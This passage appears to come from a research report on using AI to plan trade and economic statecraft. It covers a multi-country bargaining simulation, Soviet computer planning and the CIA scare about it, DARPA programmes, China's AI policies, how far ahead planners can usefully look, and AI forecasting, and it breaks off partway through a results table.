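*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates bargaining between six invented countries that trade for five years, or 20 quarters. Each country has its own products, limited production capacity, and targets for imports and exports. It can see its own figures and a public board of everyone's tariffs, but not how badly the others need a deal or the least they would accept.

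In the first quarter of each year, countries can invite one another to negotiate. They bargain in pairs and in ordinary language, for up to 50 rounds. They can agree on an importer's tariffs and on the share of its purchases that goes to a particular supplier. A deal takes effect only if both sides sign it and software can turn it into exact terms and confirm that they are possible, so a vague promise of better market access has no effect. Each country can also change its own import barriers and subsidies without anyone else's agreement.

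A deal between two countries also affects the others. When an importer grants one supplier a new share, the software calculates the share of every other supplier as follows:

new share = old share × (100% − share granted) ÷ (sum of the other suppliers' old shares)

Suppose a country buys 20% of its machinery from A, 50% from B and 30% from C, and agrees to raise A's share to 40%. That leaves 60% for B and C, which had 80% between them. Each keeps 60/80, or three quarters, of its old share, so B falls to 37.5% and C to 22.5%. Neither took part in the deal, and both have a reason to offer the importer something better next year.

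Even if a deal is valid, the supplier may not be able to deliver. If the importer needs 200 machines and A has agreed to supply 40% of them, A owes it 80. But A may also have promised 45 to another country when it can make only 100 in total. If both customers have equal priority, each gets 100/125, or 80%, of its order, so the importer receives 64 machines. It learns of the shortfall at the end of the quarter and cannot renegotiate until the following year.

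The goods that actually arrive determine each country's trade balance. The balance then enters a formula for economic growth, along with subsidies, public finances, the burden of imports and a random element. Kong and colleagues chose the formula's coefficients themselves rather than estimating them from data. They call the simulation "synthetic and non-predictive", so a strategy that wins in it may fail in a real economy.

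At the end of the game, each country gets a score from 0 to 100, made up as follows.

| Part of the score | Weight | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 20% | 10% or more | −5% or less |
| Trade balance | 20% | Exact balance | Surplus or deficit of 10% of GDP or more |
| Unemployment | 15% | 0% | 25% or more |
| Inflation | 15% | 2% | 8% or more, or −4% or less |
| Export targets | 15% | Met exactly | Missed completely |
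| Import targets | 15% | Met exactly | Missed completely |

This score penalizes a surplus as much as a deficit, which few governments would do. It also excludes how other countries are doing, so a country gains nothing directly by hurting a rival or making it dependent. TradeWar therefore tests how well agents bargain for their own prosperity, but provides little evidence of how well they would pursue economic leverage.

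### Learning from what deals deliver

Kong and colleagues tested five kinds of player over 100 games. In each game, one kind ran three countries and another ran the other three. One kind acts at random and one follows simple rules. The other three use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that is far behind today's best. PromptLLM receives the current situation and an instruction to reason step by step. MemoryLLM can also look up what happened earlier in the game.

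The researchers designed TACTIC themselves. It records what each deal delivered and keeps a profile of how trustworthy, predictable and willing to make concessions each opponent is. Before a negotiation, it plans a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback. Afterwards, it compares the result with the plan and writes down a lesson for next time. The language model's weights do not change.

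| Player | Agreement rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 38.4 |
| RuleBased | 35% | 46.9 |
| PromptLLM | 75% | 57.1 |
| MemoryLLM | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

PromptLLM was good at reaching agreement, but its deals often achieved little. In one example, a country was 24% short of its machinery export target. A fluent negotiator won broad assurances of market access, and a year later the shortfall was still 21%. A narrower deal, with an exact share and a limited tariff cut, reduced the shortfall to 10%. Someone judging only the conversations would have counted both negotiators as successes.

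When Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's parts one at a time, each raised the score by about 4 or 5 points. They acknowledge that they designed both the test and the player that won it, and that a game with hidden information and delayed results favours a player that remembers and reflects. TACTIC's advantage might be smaller in simpler bargaining. Even in this game, MemoryLLM did slightly better than TACTIC against the rule-based player.

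The researchers also tried two shocks, which start in the first quarter and last for the whole game. In the technology-controls scenario, the software closes one route for high-technology exports and puts a prohibitive tariff between the two countries. TACTIC's score fell by 16.7%, MemoryLLM's by 29.6% and PromptLLM's by 32.2%. In the energy crisis, the main energy exporter's capacity drops by half, and the scores fell by 25.3%, 38.1% and 42.3% respectively. The energy crisis may have lowered scores more because it affects all of the exporter's customers, while the technology controls close a single route. Because the software imposes both shocks on a fixed schedule, they test how well a player copes with an embargo, not how it decides whether to impose one.

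TACTIC can also carry its records from one five-year game to the next. Over 20 games against PromptLLM, its average score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. In one game, it tried to sell more vehicles to a country that kept refusing, and its shortfall barely changed. In a later game, it offered machinery instead, asked for a modest increase in its share and a small tariff cut, and reduced its machinery shortfall from 22% to 9%.

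A version of TACTIC that kept no memory between games started at 58.4 and ended at 65.2. The full version ended 8 points higher, which is good evidence that learning from earlier games helps. But that learning accounts for only about half of TACTIC's improvement, since the version without memory also gained almost 7 points.

Twenty games of five years each cover 100 years of trade. A government cannot repeat the same trade war 20 times to find out what works, so an AI planner would have to do most of this learning in a simulation, and it would also learn the simulation's errors.

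## State projects to plan and compete by computer, from Soviet cybernetics to DARPA

Researchers at universities and companies built most of the simulations described so far, but governments have also tried to plan by computer. Around 1960, Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network to plan their country's economy. In a scare much like today's, some American officials came to believe that the network would give the Soviet Union an enormous lead.

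### A network to run the Soviet economy

The idea came from cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Much of it concerns feedback, in which a system acts, measures the result and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that some Soviet economists came to see their whole economy as a system of this kind. They wanted regional computer centres to collect data from factories, and a national network to link the centres so that planners could keep adjusting the plan.

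Under Stalin, Soviet newspapers had attacked cybernetics as a capitalist pseudo-science. By 1961 the Communist Party had written it into its programme, and the press was calling computers "machines of communism".

Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel and engineer, made the first proposal for such a network. Mamali (2017), in a review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, recounts that Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1959 to suggest using computers to automate the management of the economy. Khrushchev never saw the letter, although it reached Leonid Brezhnev, who later succeeded him. A second letter reached no leader. Kitov's plan mixed military and civilian computing, and after a show trial he lost his party membership and his post.

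Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev, then designed a much larger system called OGAS (All-State Automated System). According to the New East Digital Archive, it would have connected some 20,000 large computers at important production sites to hundreds of regional centres and a central processor. The state would still have set the plan, but computer models would have helped it work out faster how much of everything the economy needed. Glushkov also wanted to replace paper money with electronic receipts and keep a file on every worker.

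### The scare in Washington

Glushkov designed OGAS to run the Soviet economy, not to choose moves against other countries. A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) task force on Soviet cybernetics nevertheless warned that automation could raise Soviet productivity so much that Moscow would be able to disrupt world markets.

On 15 October 1962 the head of the task force, John Ford, presented this threat to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's home, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later President Kennedy's assistant Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage", and concluded that if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Schlesinger thought self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries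 by 1970.

The president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel of experts, who were much less impressed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought the Soviets were doing no more planning by computer than American companies already did in total. He added that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of data the Soviets were collecting. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who was also involved, recalled that the panel called the CIA's report a fairy story. He joked that a more alarming answer would have brought his field all the money it could use for years. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, and the only modern automated plant he could find was one for bottling champagne.

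The CIA went on issuing warnings, which Gerovitch compares with what existed.

| CIA report | What the CIA reported | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Engineers were drawing up plans for a national centre on a chosen site in Moscow | The institute responsible had a few rooms and no computer. It got its own building in the mid-1970s |
| 1965 | Computer centres would be linked within regions by 1967 | The institute got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local school. Its first "network" linked two machines |
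| 1966 | 350 computer centres might become part of a national network | Most centres had a single machine, and no network connected them |

The agency got some things right. *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), a declassified CIA report, described the network as still at an early stage. It also judged that the best new Soviet computer, the BESM-6, would take years to become widely available. Soviet factories made only about 350 of them in 20 years, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers and the United States 62,500.

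Gerovitch thinks the analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for Soviet government policy. The scientists had good reason to promise a lot, because they were still trying to persuade their leaders to pay for the network.

### Why the network failed

On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the country's top leadership, to fund OGAS. There he had to listen to a speech about a poultry farm where a machine switched the lights on and off and played music when the hens laid eggs. The finance minister saw OGAS as a threat to his ministry, and the Politburo refused. The 1971 party congress backed only separate local systems.

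Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) describes numerous Soviet attempts to build a national computer network between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed. A shortage of computers was one reason, but rivalry among officials was at least as important. Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) describes how industrial ministries behaved like separate fiefdoms, each building an information system that was incompatible with the others. When civilian economists asked the defence ministry to share the network it was building, the ministry replied that the military already received all the money it asked for and the economists received none, so if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

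The data were also bad. Lower-level officials reported better results than they had achieved, and faster computers could not correct for that. Computers also multiplied the paperwork. About 4 billion documents a year circulated through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

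Much of the real economy did not appear in the documents. Peters describes the *tolkachi*, or "pushers", who got factories what they needed outside the official plan. A network fed with official figures would have missed these deals, and recording them would have exposed the people who made them. Reformers also needed the support of the officials whose power and habits they wanted to change.

The scare may have had more effect in the United States than cybernetics had on the Soviet economy. From 1963 the Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, spent heavily on AI and computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. It later paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Gerovitch argues that the scare drew officials' attention to this research, although it is hard to say how much of the funding resulted from it. The office's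 first head, J. C. R. Licklider, had already been interested in the subject for years.

A government can evidently come to fear a rival's planning system that barely exists, especially if its main evidence is what the rival's scientists hope to build. But OGAS never ran, so its failure cannot show whether a state that planned by computer would gain an advantage, or settle the old economic argument about whether central planners can ever know enough.

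Computers are no longer scarce, and an AI planner for tariffs or export controls would have an easier job than OGAS. It would advise a few officials on a few decisions, mostly from trade and company data, and would not need every factory manager to obey it. The Soviet problem with data could still return in a milder form. A company has reason to exaggerate its dependence on a foreign supplier if it wants a subsidy, or to understate it if it wants to keep buying from that supplier.

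### DARPA's theory of economic statecraft

DARPA, formerly ARPA, has a programme on economic competition between states called National Security Economic Theory (NASCENT). The agency's Information Processing Techniques Office, which recently went back to using that name, runs the programme. DARPA invited proposals from researchers on 23 February 2026. NASCENT aims to develop a quantitative theory of geoeconomics that would let governments base economic statecraft on evidence.

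In a presentation to applicants that day, *National Security Economic Theory (NASCENT)*, the programme's manager explained why he thinks this is needed (Dewhurst, 2026). He contrasted two cases. In 1956 an American threat to the pound ended the Suez Crisis, in which Britain had joined an attack on Egypt. In 2026, by his account, American oil and financial sanctions were making no meaningful difference to Russia's war in Ukraine. He suggested that the world economy may have become too complex for the old instruments, or that governments may lack precise instruments and not know when the ones they have will work. The comparison is loose, because Britain was an ally that relied on American goodwill and Russia is an adversary with other customers for its oil. But governments do lack knowledge of when their instruments will work, as the models of economic leverage showed.

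DARPA is scathing about existing theory. In *NASCENT Q&A* (2026), its answers to applicants' questions, it complains that the theory has been around for decades without changing how governments behave. It says some of the theory is not quantitative and the rest depends on assumptions that make it useless in practice. If an applicant invented the existing theory, DARPA adds, "that's not a mark in your favor". The complaint fits some of the best-known work, such as Clayton and colleagues' model, which assumes full information.

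According to DARPA's *NASCENT* page (2026), the programme tests whether three existing fields can together supply something better: mechanism design, formal methods and experimental economics. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules, such as those of an auction, under which people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Formal methods are computer science techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. Experimental economics tests theories by watching how people make decisions under controlled conditions.

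Suppose a government wants half of its country's magnets to come from friendly suppliers within five years. It will spend no more than $1 billion, and the companies involved have to make a profit. Researchers would express these goals mathematically, along with the permitted measures and how different kinds of company respond to them. Software could then check whether any combination of measures meets all the goals. Finding that none does would still be useful, because the government would know to spend more, wait longer or accept a smaller share from friendly suppliers.

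Dewhurst is more interested in creating new markets than in choosing better tariffs. In *The Economics Aficionado* (2026), a DARPA podcast, he imagines a market that companies prefer because it is more competitive, and that also brings production of a critical commodity back to the United States. He wants "playbooks" that officials could reuse in different situations. A playbook would start from the desired outcome and work backwards to the first step, as dynamic programming does. Ideally, it would give officials the best next move whatever their rivals did, though he says this is impossible in the real world and useful only as a goal.

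According to Dewhurst's presentation, NASCENT is not an attempt to build a giant simulation of the world economy, and the programme will not make policy.

In the first of two phases, research teams develop a common set of terms and categories so they can combine their results. The second phase, if it goes ahead, is six times as long and lets the teams revise these categories as the theory develops. A separate team tests the theory in war games and in tabletop exercises for senior decision-makers. The players receive the theory before they learn the topic, so its inventors cannot tailor it to a particular scenario. According to Tel Aviv University's summary of the call (2026), the programme should end with a toolbox of algorithms, guides and research papers.

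Very little of this has to involve AI. DARPA accepts anything from pencil-and-paper mathematics to formal methods combined with transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. It also warns applicants against "slop", meaning work that looks professional but lacks rigour or hides an obvious point under jargon. People write slop too, but language models could produce it fast enough to overwhelm the team that tests the theories. Dewhurst does hope to partly automate the design of new markets, or at least make it much cheaper.

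In his picture of success, White House officials push a button, get a recommendation and create six new markets. He calls this "laughably not close to reality", and NASCENT is not yet a tool that anyone could use against a rival. He also says that the programme might fail, and that he may know within about 12 years whether it succeeded.

If the theory does work, other states may use it too, because DARPA expects it to be public. DARPA argues that America's adversaries rely on state control and will not use a theory built on free markets effectively, if at all. The history of cybernetics is a reason to doubt this. While Soviet newspapers were denouncing cybernetics as hostile to the people, Soviet military engineers were reading Wiener in classified libraries and designing control systems on his principles. They avoided his vocabulary, for example by writing "data" instead of "information".

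### Searching markets for weaknesses

In August 2026, DARPA announced Intrinsic Market Resilience, a programme with a more specific role for AI. It concerns electronic markets, including those for shares, bonds, energy and computing power. An attacker might be able to cause chaos in such a market without breaking into any computer, by using the market in ways its designers did not expect. DARPA wants tools that combine language models with rigorous analysis to model a market's design automatically, find hidden weaknesses and recommend repairs.

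A hypothetical electricity market shows how a language model and a search program could work together. The market's rules let suppliers withdraw an offer without penalty until five minutes before delivery. The language model turns the rulebook into a precise model of who may do what, and when. The search program then looks systematically for a series of permitted moves that ends in a shortage. It finds that an attacker can offer a large amount of cheap power, wait for other suppliers to shut down their generators in response, and then withdraw the offer at the last moment. The tool proposes a deposit that suppliers lose if they withdraw late, adds it to the model and repeats the search to see whether the attack still works.

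Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. A language model can read a long rulebook quickly but may overlook an attack, whereas a systematic search can rule out every attack of a certain kind but needs the rules in exact form. The result still depends on the language model translating the rules correctly. If it misreads the rule on withdrawals, the search may prove only that a market with a different withdrawal rule is safe.

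DARPA presents the programme purely as a defence of American markets. But the first half of the process would be just as useful to an attacker, since anyone who can read a foreign market's rules could search them for weaknesses without fixing any. DARPA has announced the programme but has not shown a working tool.

Another of Dewhurst's programmes, Anticipatory and Adaptive Anti-Money Laundering, is already under way and deals with evasion, which the models of trade restrictions handle badly. Some researchers write software to detect laundered money while others invent schemes to fool it, and both sides should improve as they compete. Sanctioned states have good reason to launder money, and Dewhurst says that North Korea launders more than half of the funds for its nuclear programme. He calls the early results promising but leaves other agencies to decide whether to use the software.

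### What China's official plans say

China has announced much broader ambitions for AI than these, but mostly in industry and public services. The main policy is the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's central government. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, daily life, governance and international cooperation. Its target is for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

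Under the part on governance, officials should use AI in running cities, handling government paperwork, supervising public tenders, warning of disasters and policing. They should also get better at using it for "maintaining and shaping national security", which could cover almost anything. This part mentions simulation only for the environment and the national carbon market, not for tariffs, export controls or policy for the economy as a whole. A proposal elsewhere in the document to use AI to assess risks to employment comes closer, but it is about China's own workers.

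AI is also prominent in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo describes AI as the organizing logic of a broad transformation of industry, while Ben Murphy calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". The outline covers computing power, algorithms, data and their uses in chapters 12 to 14, and macroeconomic governance separately in chapter 20. The many mentions of AI are therefore poor evidence that economic officials plan with it, although the separation does not prove that they work without it.

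The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, would be an obvious place for an AI planner. Its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) describes how the commission coordinated economic policy in 2025. Officials checked that policies were consistent with one another, helped provinces do the same and tried to guide the public's expectations. This account does not mention AI, although the commission lists AI elsewhere among the technologies in which it says China leads the world.

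A ministry that had a good AI planner might well keep it secret, so the lack of any mention in public documents is only weak evidence that none exists. But inferring a working system from China's general enthusiasm for AI would repeat the CIA's mistake.

Some Chinese research comes closer to the Soviet idea. Chen and Yin (2026) interviewed the mathematician Chen Mufa for an article on the website of China's statistics bureau. Since 2021, he and his colleagues at Jiangsu Normal University have been revising a theory by an earlier Chinese mathematician, Hua Luogeng, about how an economy's industries depend on one another. Their algorithm looks for a balance among the industries and analyses whether that balance is stable. Chen and Yin present the work as a service to national strategy, but do not report that officials have used it to make a decision. Chen Mufa stresses that such calculations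 depend on accurate data, which Soviet planners rarely had.

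## What faster and deeper planning can gain

An AI planner could help a state by producing plans sooner (speed), testing more options and more of a rival's possible replies (breadth), or following the consequences of a move further ahead (depth). The gain from speed is the easiest to measure and is usually small. The gain from depth is harder to measure but could matter more, because planning one move further ahead than a rival may sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion about what to do.

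### How much time faster planning saves

A decision cycle consists of observing, planning, deciding, carrying out the decision and seeing the result. Suppose a trade ministry takes 100 days to complete one. It spends 15 days gathering information, 20 planning, 25 getting ministers and lawyers to agree and 20 putting the measure into force, and then waits 20 days for results. A planner that worked instantly would shorten the cycle to 80 days, so the ministry could act 1.25 times as often. A planner ten times as fast as the staff would do almost as well, shortening the cycle to 82 days.

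If a ministry speeds up only its planning, the speedup of the whole cycle is limited to one divided by the share of the cycle spent on everything else. The ministry could double its pace only if planning already took up at least half of the cycle.

Faster planning may speed up quick moves a lot. A government can order a tariff or refuse an export licence with a signature, and in a heated dispute planning might take five days of an eight-day cycle. Instant planning would then make the cycle 2.7 times as fast. Slow moves gain much less. A rare-earth mine takes around eight years, so if a ministry spends 100 days planning one, instant planning saves about 3% of the total. Chip factories also take years to build, and an alliance has to wait for other countries' parliaments and elections.

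Even a government that can move quickly may not know what its last move did if it acts again too soon. A language model had this problem when it changed simulated workers' taxes too often.

The ministry might do better to keep its 20 days of planning and use them to test more plans. If the planner can work out and test a plan in an hour, it can test 480 in that time.

### Where moving first pays

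Acting before a rival helps most when the move is visible and hard to reverse, so that the rival has to adapt to it. Suppose two countries are deciding how many magnets to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus their combined output. If they choose at the same time, each does best by making 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. If one country first builds a factory to make 60, the other does best by making only 30. The price falls to 30, the first country earns 1,800, and the second earns 900.

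Economists call the first country a Stackelberg leader. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) studies two firms that can each commit early or wait. When the model assumes that people reason only a few steps about one another, as experiments suggest, neither firm takes the full leader's share. In some outcomes the first mover commits to producing more than it would if both firms chose at the same time, but less than a Stackelberg leader would. In the magnet example, a country that built for 50 would earn 1,750 and its rival 1,225, so the rival would lose far less than it would against a Stackelberg leader.

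Moves that are hard to reverse tend to be slow. A country that starts building its factory 20 days early gains only a small lead in a competition that lasts for years. Tariffs are quick, but a government can withdraw them just as quickly, as the United States did with the 100% tariff it threatened in October 2025. Speed should be worth most for moves that are both quick and hard to reverse, such as signing a contract for the whole output of the only other mine, or buying up stocks before an export control takes effect. A few days can decide who gets the supply, and the loser cannot easily undo the deal.

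### Testing more options

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, measured what breadth adds in a simple puzzle where the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The researchers gave 100 of these puzzles to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When it wrote out its reasoning in one go, it solved 4%. About 60% of those attempts had already failed after the first step, and the model could not go back. They then had it propose several possible first steps, rate each one's chance of leading to 24 as sure, maybe or impossible, and continue only from the best. It solved 45% of the puzzles when it kept one candidate at each step and 74% when it kept five.

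GPT-4 solved more of the puzzles by discarding bad beginnings early than by making more attempts. When it made 100 separate attempts at each puzzle and only the best one counted, it solved 49%.

Today's models are far stronger, so the percentages are out of date, but a trade ministry has the same reason to keep several plans under consideration until it has examined them. Considering many possibilities in advance can also make a government faster, because once it has worked out its reply to a hundred possible foreign measures, it can answer one of them the next day. The puzzle is easier than trade policy in one important way, though, because anyone can check whether the answer is 24.

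### How a trap works

The idea that a far-sighted state could set traps for its rival depends on the planning horizon. Pruet and colleagues define this as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably evaluate, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information quality. In a trap, a move seems attractive until the planner looks a certain number of steps ahead. Their example is a reorganisation of military logistics.

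Cheap supply that turns into dependence is an economic version of this. In an invented example, country A is deciding whether to drop its tariff on magnets from country B. If it keeps the tariff, it neither gains nor loses.

| Move | What happens | Effect on A | A's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drops its tariff and gets cheaper magnets | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | B sells below cost until A's only magnet factory closes | +2 | +6 |
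| 3 | A starts building a new factory, which will take years | −1 | +5 |
| 4 | B stops exporting magnets until A makes political concessions | −15 | −10 |

A planner that looks two moves ahead predicts a gain of 6 from dropping the tariff and recommends doing so, while one that looks four moves ahead predicts a loss of 10 and recommends keeping it. The shallower planner will detect the danger at the third move, when the export ban is only two moves away, but the old factory will already have closed. A trap like this works only if the victim can't detect the harm until it is too late to avoid it.

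Planners that look one, two or three moves ahead all give the same bad advice, so the extra depth gains nothing until the planner looks four moves ahead. The advice then saves the country 10 points compared with looking three moves ahead.

Research on board games supports this part of the argument. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a trap in chess as a position from which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. If the win takes three moves, counting both players' moves, a program has to search four moves deep to avoid the mistake that leads there. The magnet example has the same structure, but country A loses only some of its independence, so it is closer to what the researchers call a soft trap, a bad move that leaves a player worse off but doesn't lose at once. According to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial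 Search Methods* (2012), soft traps are pervasive even in grandmaster chess.

Planning further ahead takes much more computing power. If each side has ten options at every move, a state that checks every sequence needs ten times as much computing power to look one move further. Good programs need a smaller increase because they skip unpromising sequences, but a state with a large lead in computing power may still see only a little further than its rival. The extra depth matters if it reveals a trap that the rival's search doesn't reach.

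Pruet and colleagues add that a state which believes its rival is short-sighted has a reason to set traps that would gain it a lot if they work and lose it little if they fail. If country B would gain 10 from a successful trap and lose 1 from a failed one, it gains on average when the chance of success is above one in eleven. AI could make such schemes cheaper to design, but carrying them out may still be expensive. If country A buys the cheap magnets and also pays to keep its own factory open, the trap fails and country B's money has gone to helping A's carmakers.

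Looking four moves ahead may not be enough either. An export ban gives every customer a reason to find another supplier, as China's rare-earth controls did, so country B might decide against the ban if it planned eight moves ahead.

### The research behind the argument

Pruet and colleagues cite two works for this argument, and neither tests it. They cite Yao and colleagues for the planning horizon, but the tasks in that work take one to ten steps and have no opponent.

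The source cited for the claim that one side can set traps the other cannot avoid is *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004). It is about how people guess what others are thinking, mostly in games where everyone chooses at the same time. In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random should guess about 33. If everyone reasons that way, 22 is better, and so on down to zero. Real groups average between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fits the results of many games.

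These steps involve reasoning about other people's reasoning, and someone who is good at them may still be poor at looking several moves ahead. The researchers left limited look-ahead to future work. They also expected further thinking to bring diminishing benefits, because a player who takes many steps ends up with nearly the same beliefs as one who takes one more. This gives little reason to expect a sudden jump.

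A planner that looks very far ahead may prepare for brilliant replies that its rival will never think of. In the guessing game, if the average guess is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who has reasoned all the way to zero will probably lose to someone who has not. In five sets of experiments, Camerer and colleagues calculated how much a player could have gained by knowing exactly how others would choose. A player using their model of limited reasoning would have captured between 17% and 71% of that gain. A player who assumed that everyone was perfectly rational would have captured at most 39%, and in one set would have lost money.

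### When looking further ahead does not help

Traps are common in some games and rare in others. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 200 grandmaster chess games after 47 moves, counting both players' moves, and found a shallow trap in about 12% of them. They consider such traps highly unlikely in the board game Go. Chess can end abruptly because the outcome depends on one piece, the king, while Go players compete for territory across the whole board. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that moves in Go can have long-term effects that the kind of short search used in chess does not easily find.

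Economic rivalry probably resembles both chess and Go. A dispute over a chokepoint is like chess, because losing a single input can stop a whole industry. The slower competition over productivity, skills and investment is more like Go, and seeing one move further ahead is less likely to change its result suddenly.

More computing power does not guarantee that a planner will see a trap either. The researchers tested a method called UCT, which samples the most promising lines of play and averages the results, whereas an older chess program would check every reply. Averaging can hide a danger. If nine of a rival's ten replies would leave a country 6 points better off and the tenth 10 points worse off, the average is a gain of 4.4, but a competent rival will choose the tenth. UCT gradually concentrates on the rival's best replies, but this can take a very long time.

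In one chess position, UCT, a search method that concentrates on promising lines of play, gave a score of −0.066 to a move that led into a trap. The move was a certain loss and should have scored −1, but its score was almost the same as the −0.056 UCT gave to the move it ranked highest. Even with ten times the effort that an exhaustive search needed, UCT still usually missed traps that were five or more moves deep. It spent nearly 70% of its time searching beyond the fifth move, along lines that seemed promising, when the danger was closer.

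In some games, extra search even makes decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed this for UCT, a widely used search algorithm, in games invented for the purpose. Other researchers had found the same effect in exhaustive search in the 1980s. The effect is strongest when players have many options, similar positions have very different values, and the program scores positions crudely, but it is not widespread in real games. Trade policy offers many options, but a 20% tariff usually has much the same effect as a 21% tariff, and that similarity should offer some protection.

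A bigger worry for economic planning is that the simulation may be wrong. If a planner predicts each move correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four moves in a row right 66% of the time and ten in a row right 35% of the time. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows why errors in a model can make it better to plan fewer moves ahead.

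Researchers created 1,000 small random decision problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions per situation. For each problem, a program built a model from a limited number of examples of what the actions did, then used that model to plan. The researchers scored the plans in the true problem over a horizon of about 100 steps. When the program had few examples, plans made for a shorter horizon did better. The best planning horizon grew longer as the number of examples increased.

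This happens because a short-sighted planner has few plans to choose from. If only the immediate reward counts, one plan is best whatever happens later. As the horizon lengthens, more plans could turn out best, depending on what the model predicts. Problems of this size have 1,024 possible plans, and with a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be best. The planner is then more likely to pick one that looks good only because of a mistake in the model.

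These problems involved no rival who could change tactics. A government has seen only a few trade wars between large powers, all of them different, so its position is closer to that of the program with few examples. It may have to plan only a short way ahead, however powerful its computers are.

### Avoiding a trap without seeing it

The argument about traps also assumes that the target cannot do the same analysis. Country A might rent a similar AI system, or ask an ally that has one for help. It also does not need to search four moves ahead if it follows a simple rule, such as never letting one foreign supplier provide more than half of an essential input.

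The danger in the magnet example is well known. Hirschman described in 1945 how states turn trade into political influence. A country may still come to depend on a single foreign supplier because its carmakers choose where to buy. They benefit from the low price, while the whole country bears the risk of a later embargo. Better foresight in the trade ministry would not change that unless the government was willing to make someone pay for a second supplier.

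### Acting on the plan

Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military that cannot absorb AI will not benefit from it, however much is available. In ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Defense Department does not need a wake-up call about AI but needs "to get out of bed". Another expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that officials had enough information about AI but did not yet feel convinced by it.

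Institutions can also adopt a tool without gaining much from it. Pruet and colleagues compare AI with electricity, which factory owners at first used only to replace a central source of mechanical power. A trade ministry could make a similar mistake by using AI to write the same memos faster and sending them through the same committees.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that a computer can scan a network or copy a file almost instantly, but cyber operations as a whole are much slower because people and bureaucracies have to deal with the wider strategy. Lohn expects this to continue as long as people want to stay in control. If people and bureaucracies slow even operations carried out with software, they probably slow economic policy at least as much, since a measure may need a legal review, talks with allies and a customs service that can enforce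 it.

Leaders could respond by delegating more. If the ministry with the 100-day cycle had instant planning and also let the AI system make most decisions, cutting approval from 25 days to 5, its cycle would fall to 60 days and it could act 1.67 times as often. That is more than instant planning alone would achieve, but carrying out the measure and waiting for results would still take 40 days. Lohn doubts that even full delegation to superhuman machines would remove every delay. The people affected want different things and often have not said what they want, so a person or system has to find out.

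Lohn suggests that fear of an adversary gaining an advantage by using AI in strategic decisions could do more to speed up its adoption than real advances in the technology. A ministry might then hand over its decisions before anyone has shown that the AI can plan even four moves ahead.

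## How well AI predicts economies and rival governments

A planner can avoid a trap like the one with the magnets only if it predicts its rival's moves correctly. By late 2026, AI systems could forecast world events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. Researchers have much less evidence that AI can predict how a particular government will respond to a particular move, which is the kind of prediction strategic planning depends on most.

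### Forecasting world events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds regular contests between AI programs, or bots, and its own professional forecasters. In spring 2026 both sides answered the same 99 questions about the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. They gave probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into a team forecast, did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions, and scored the teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

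| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
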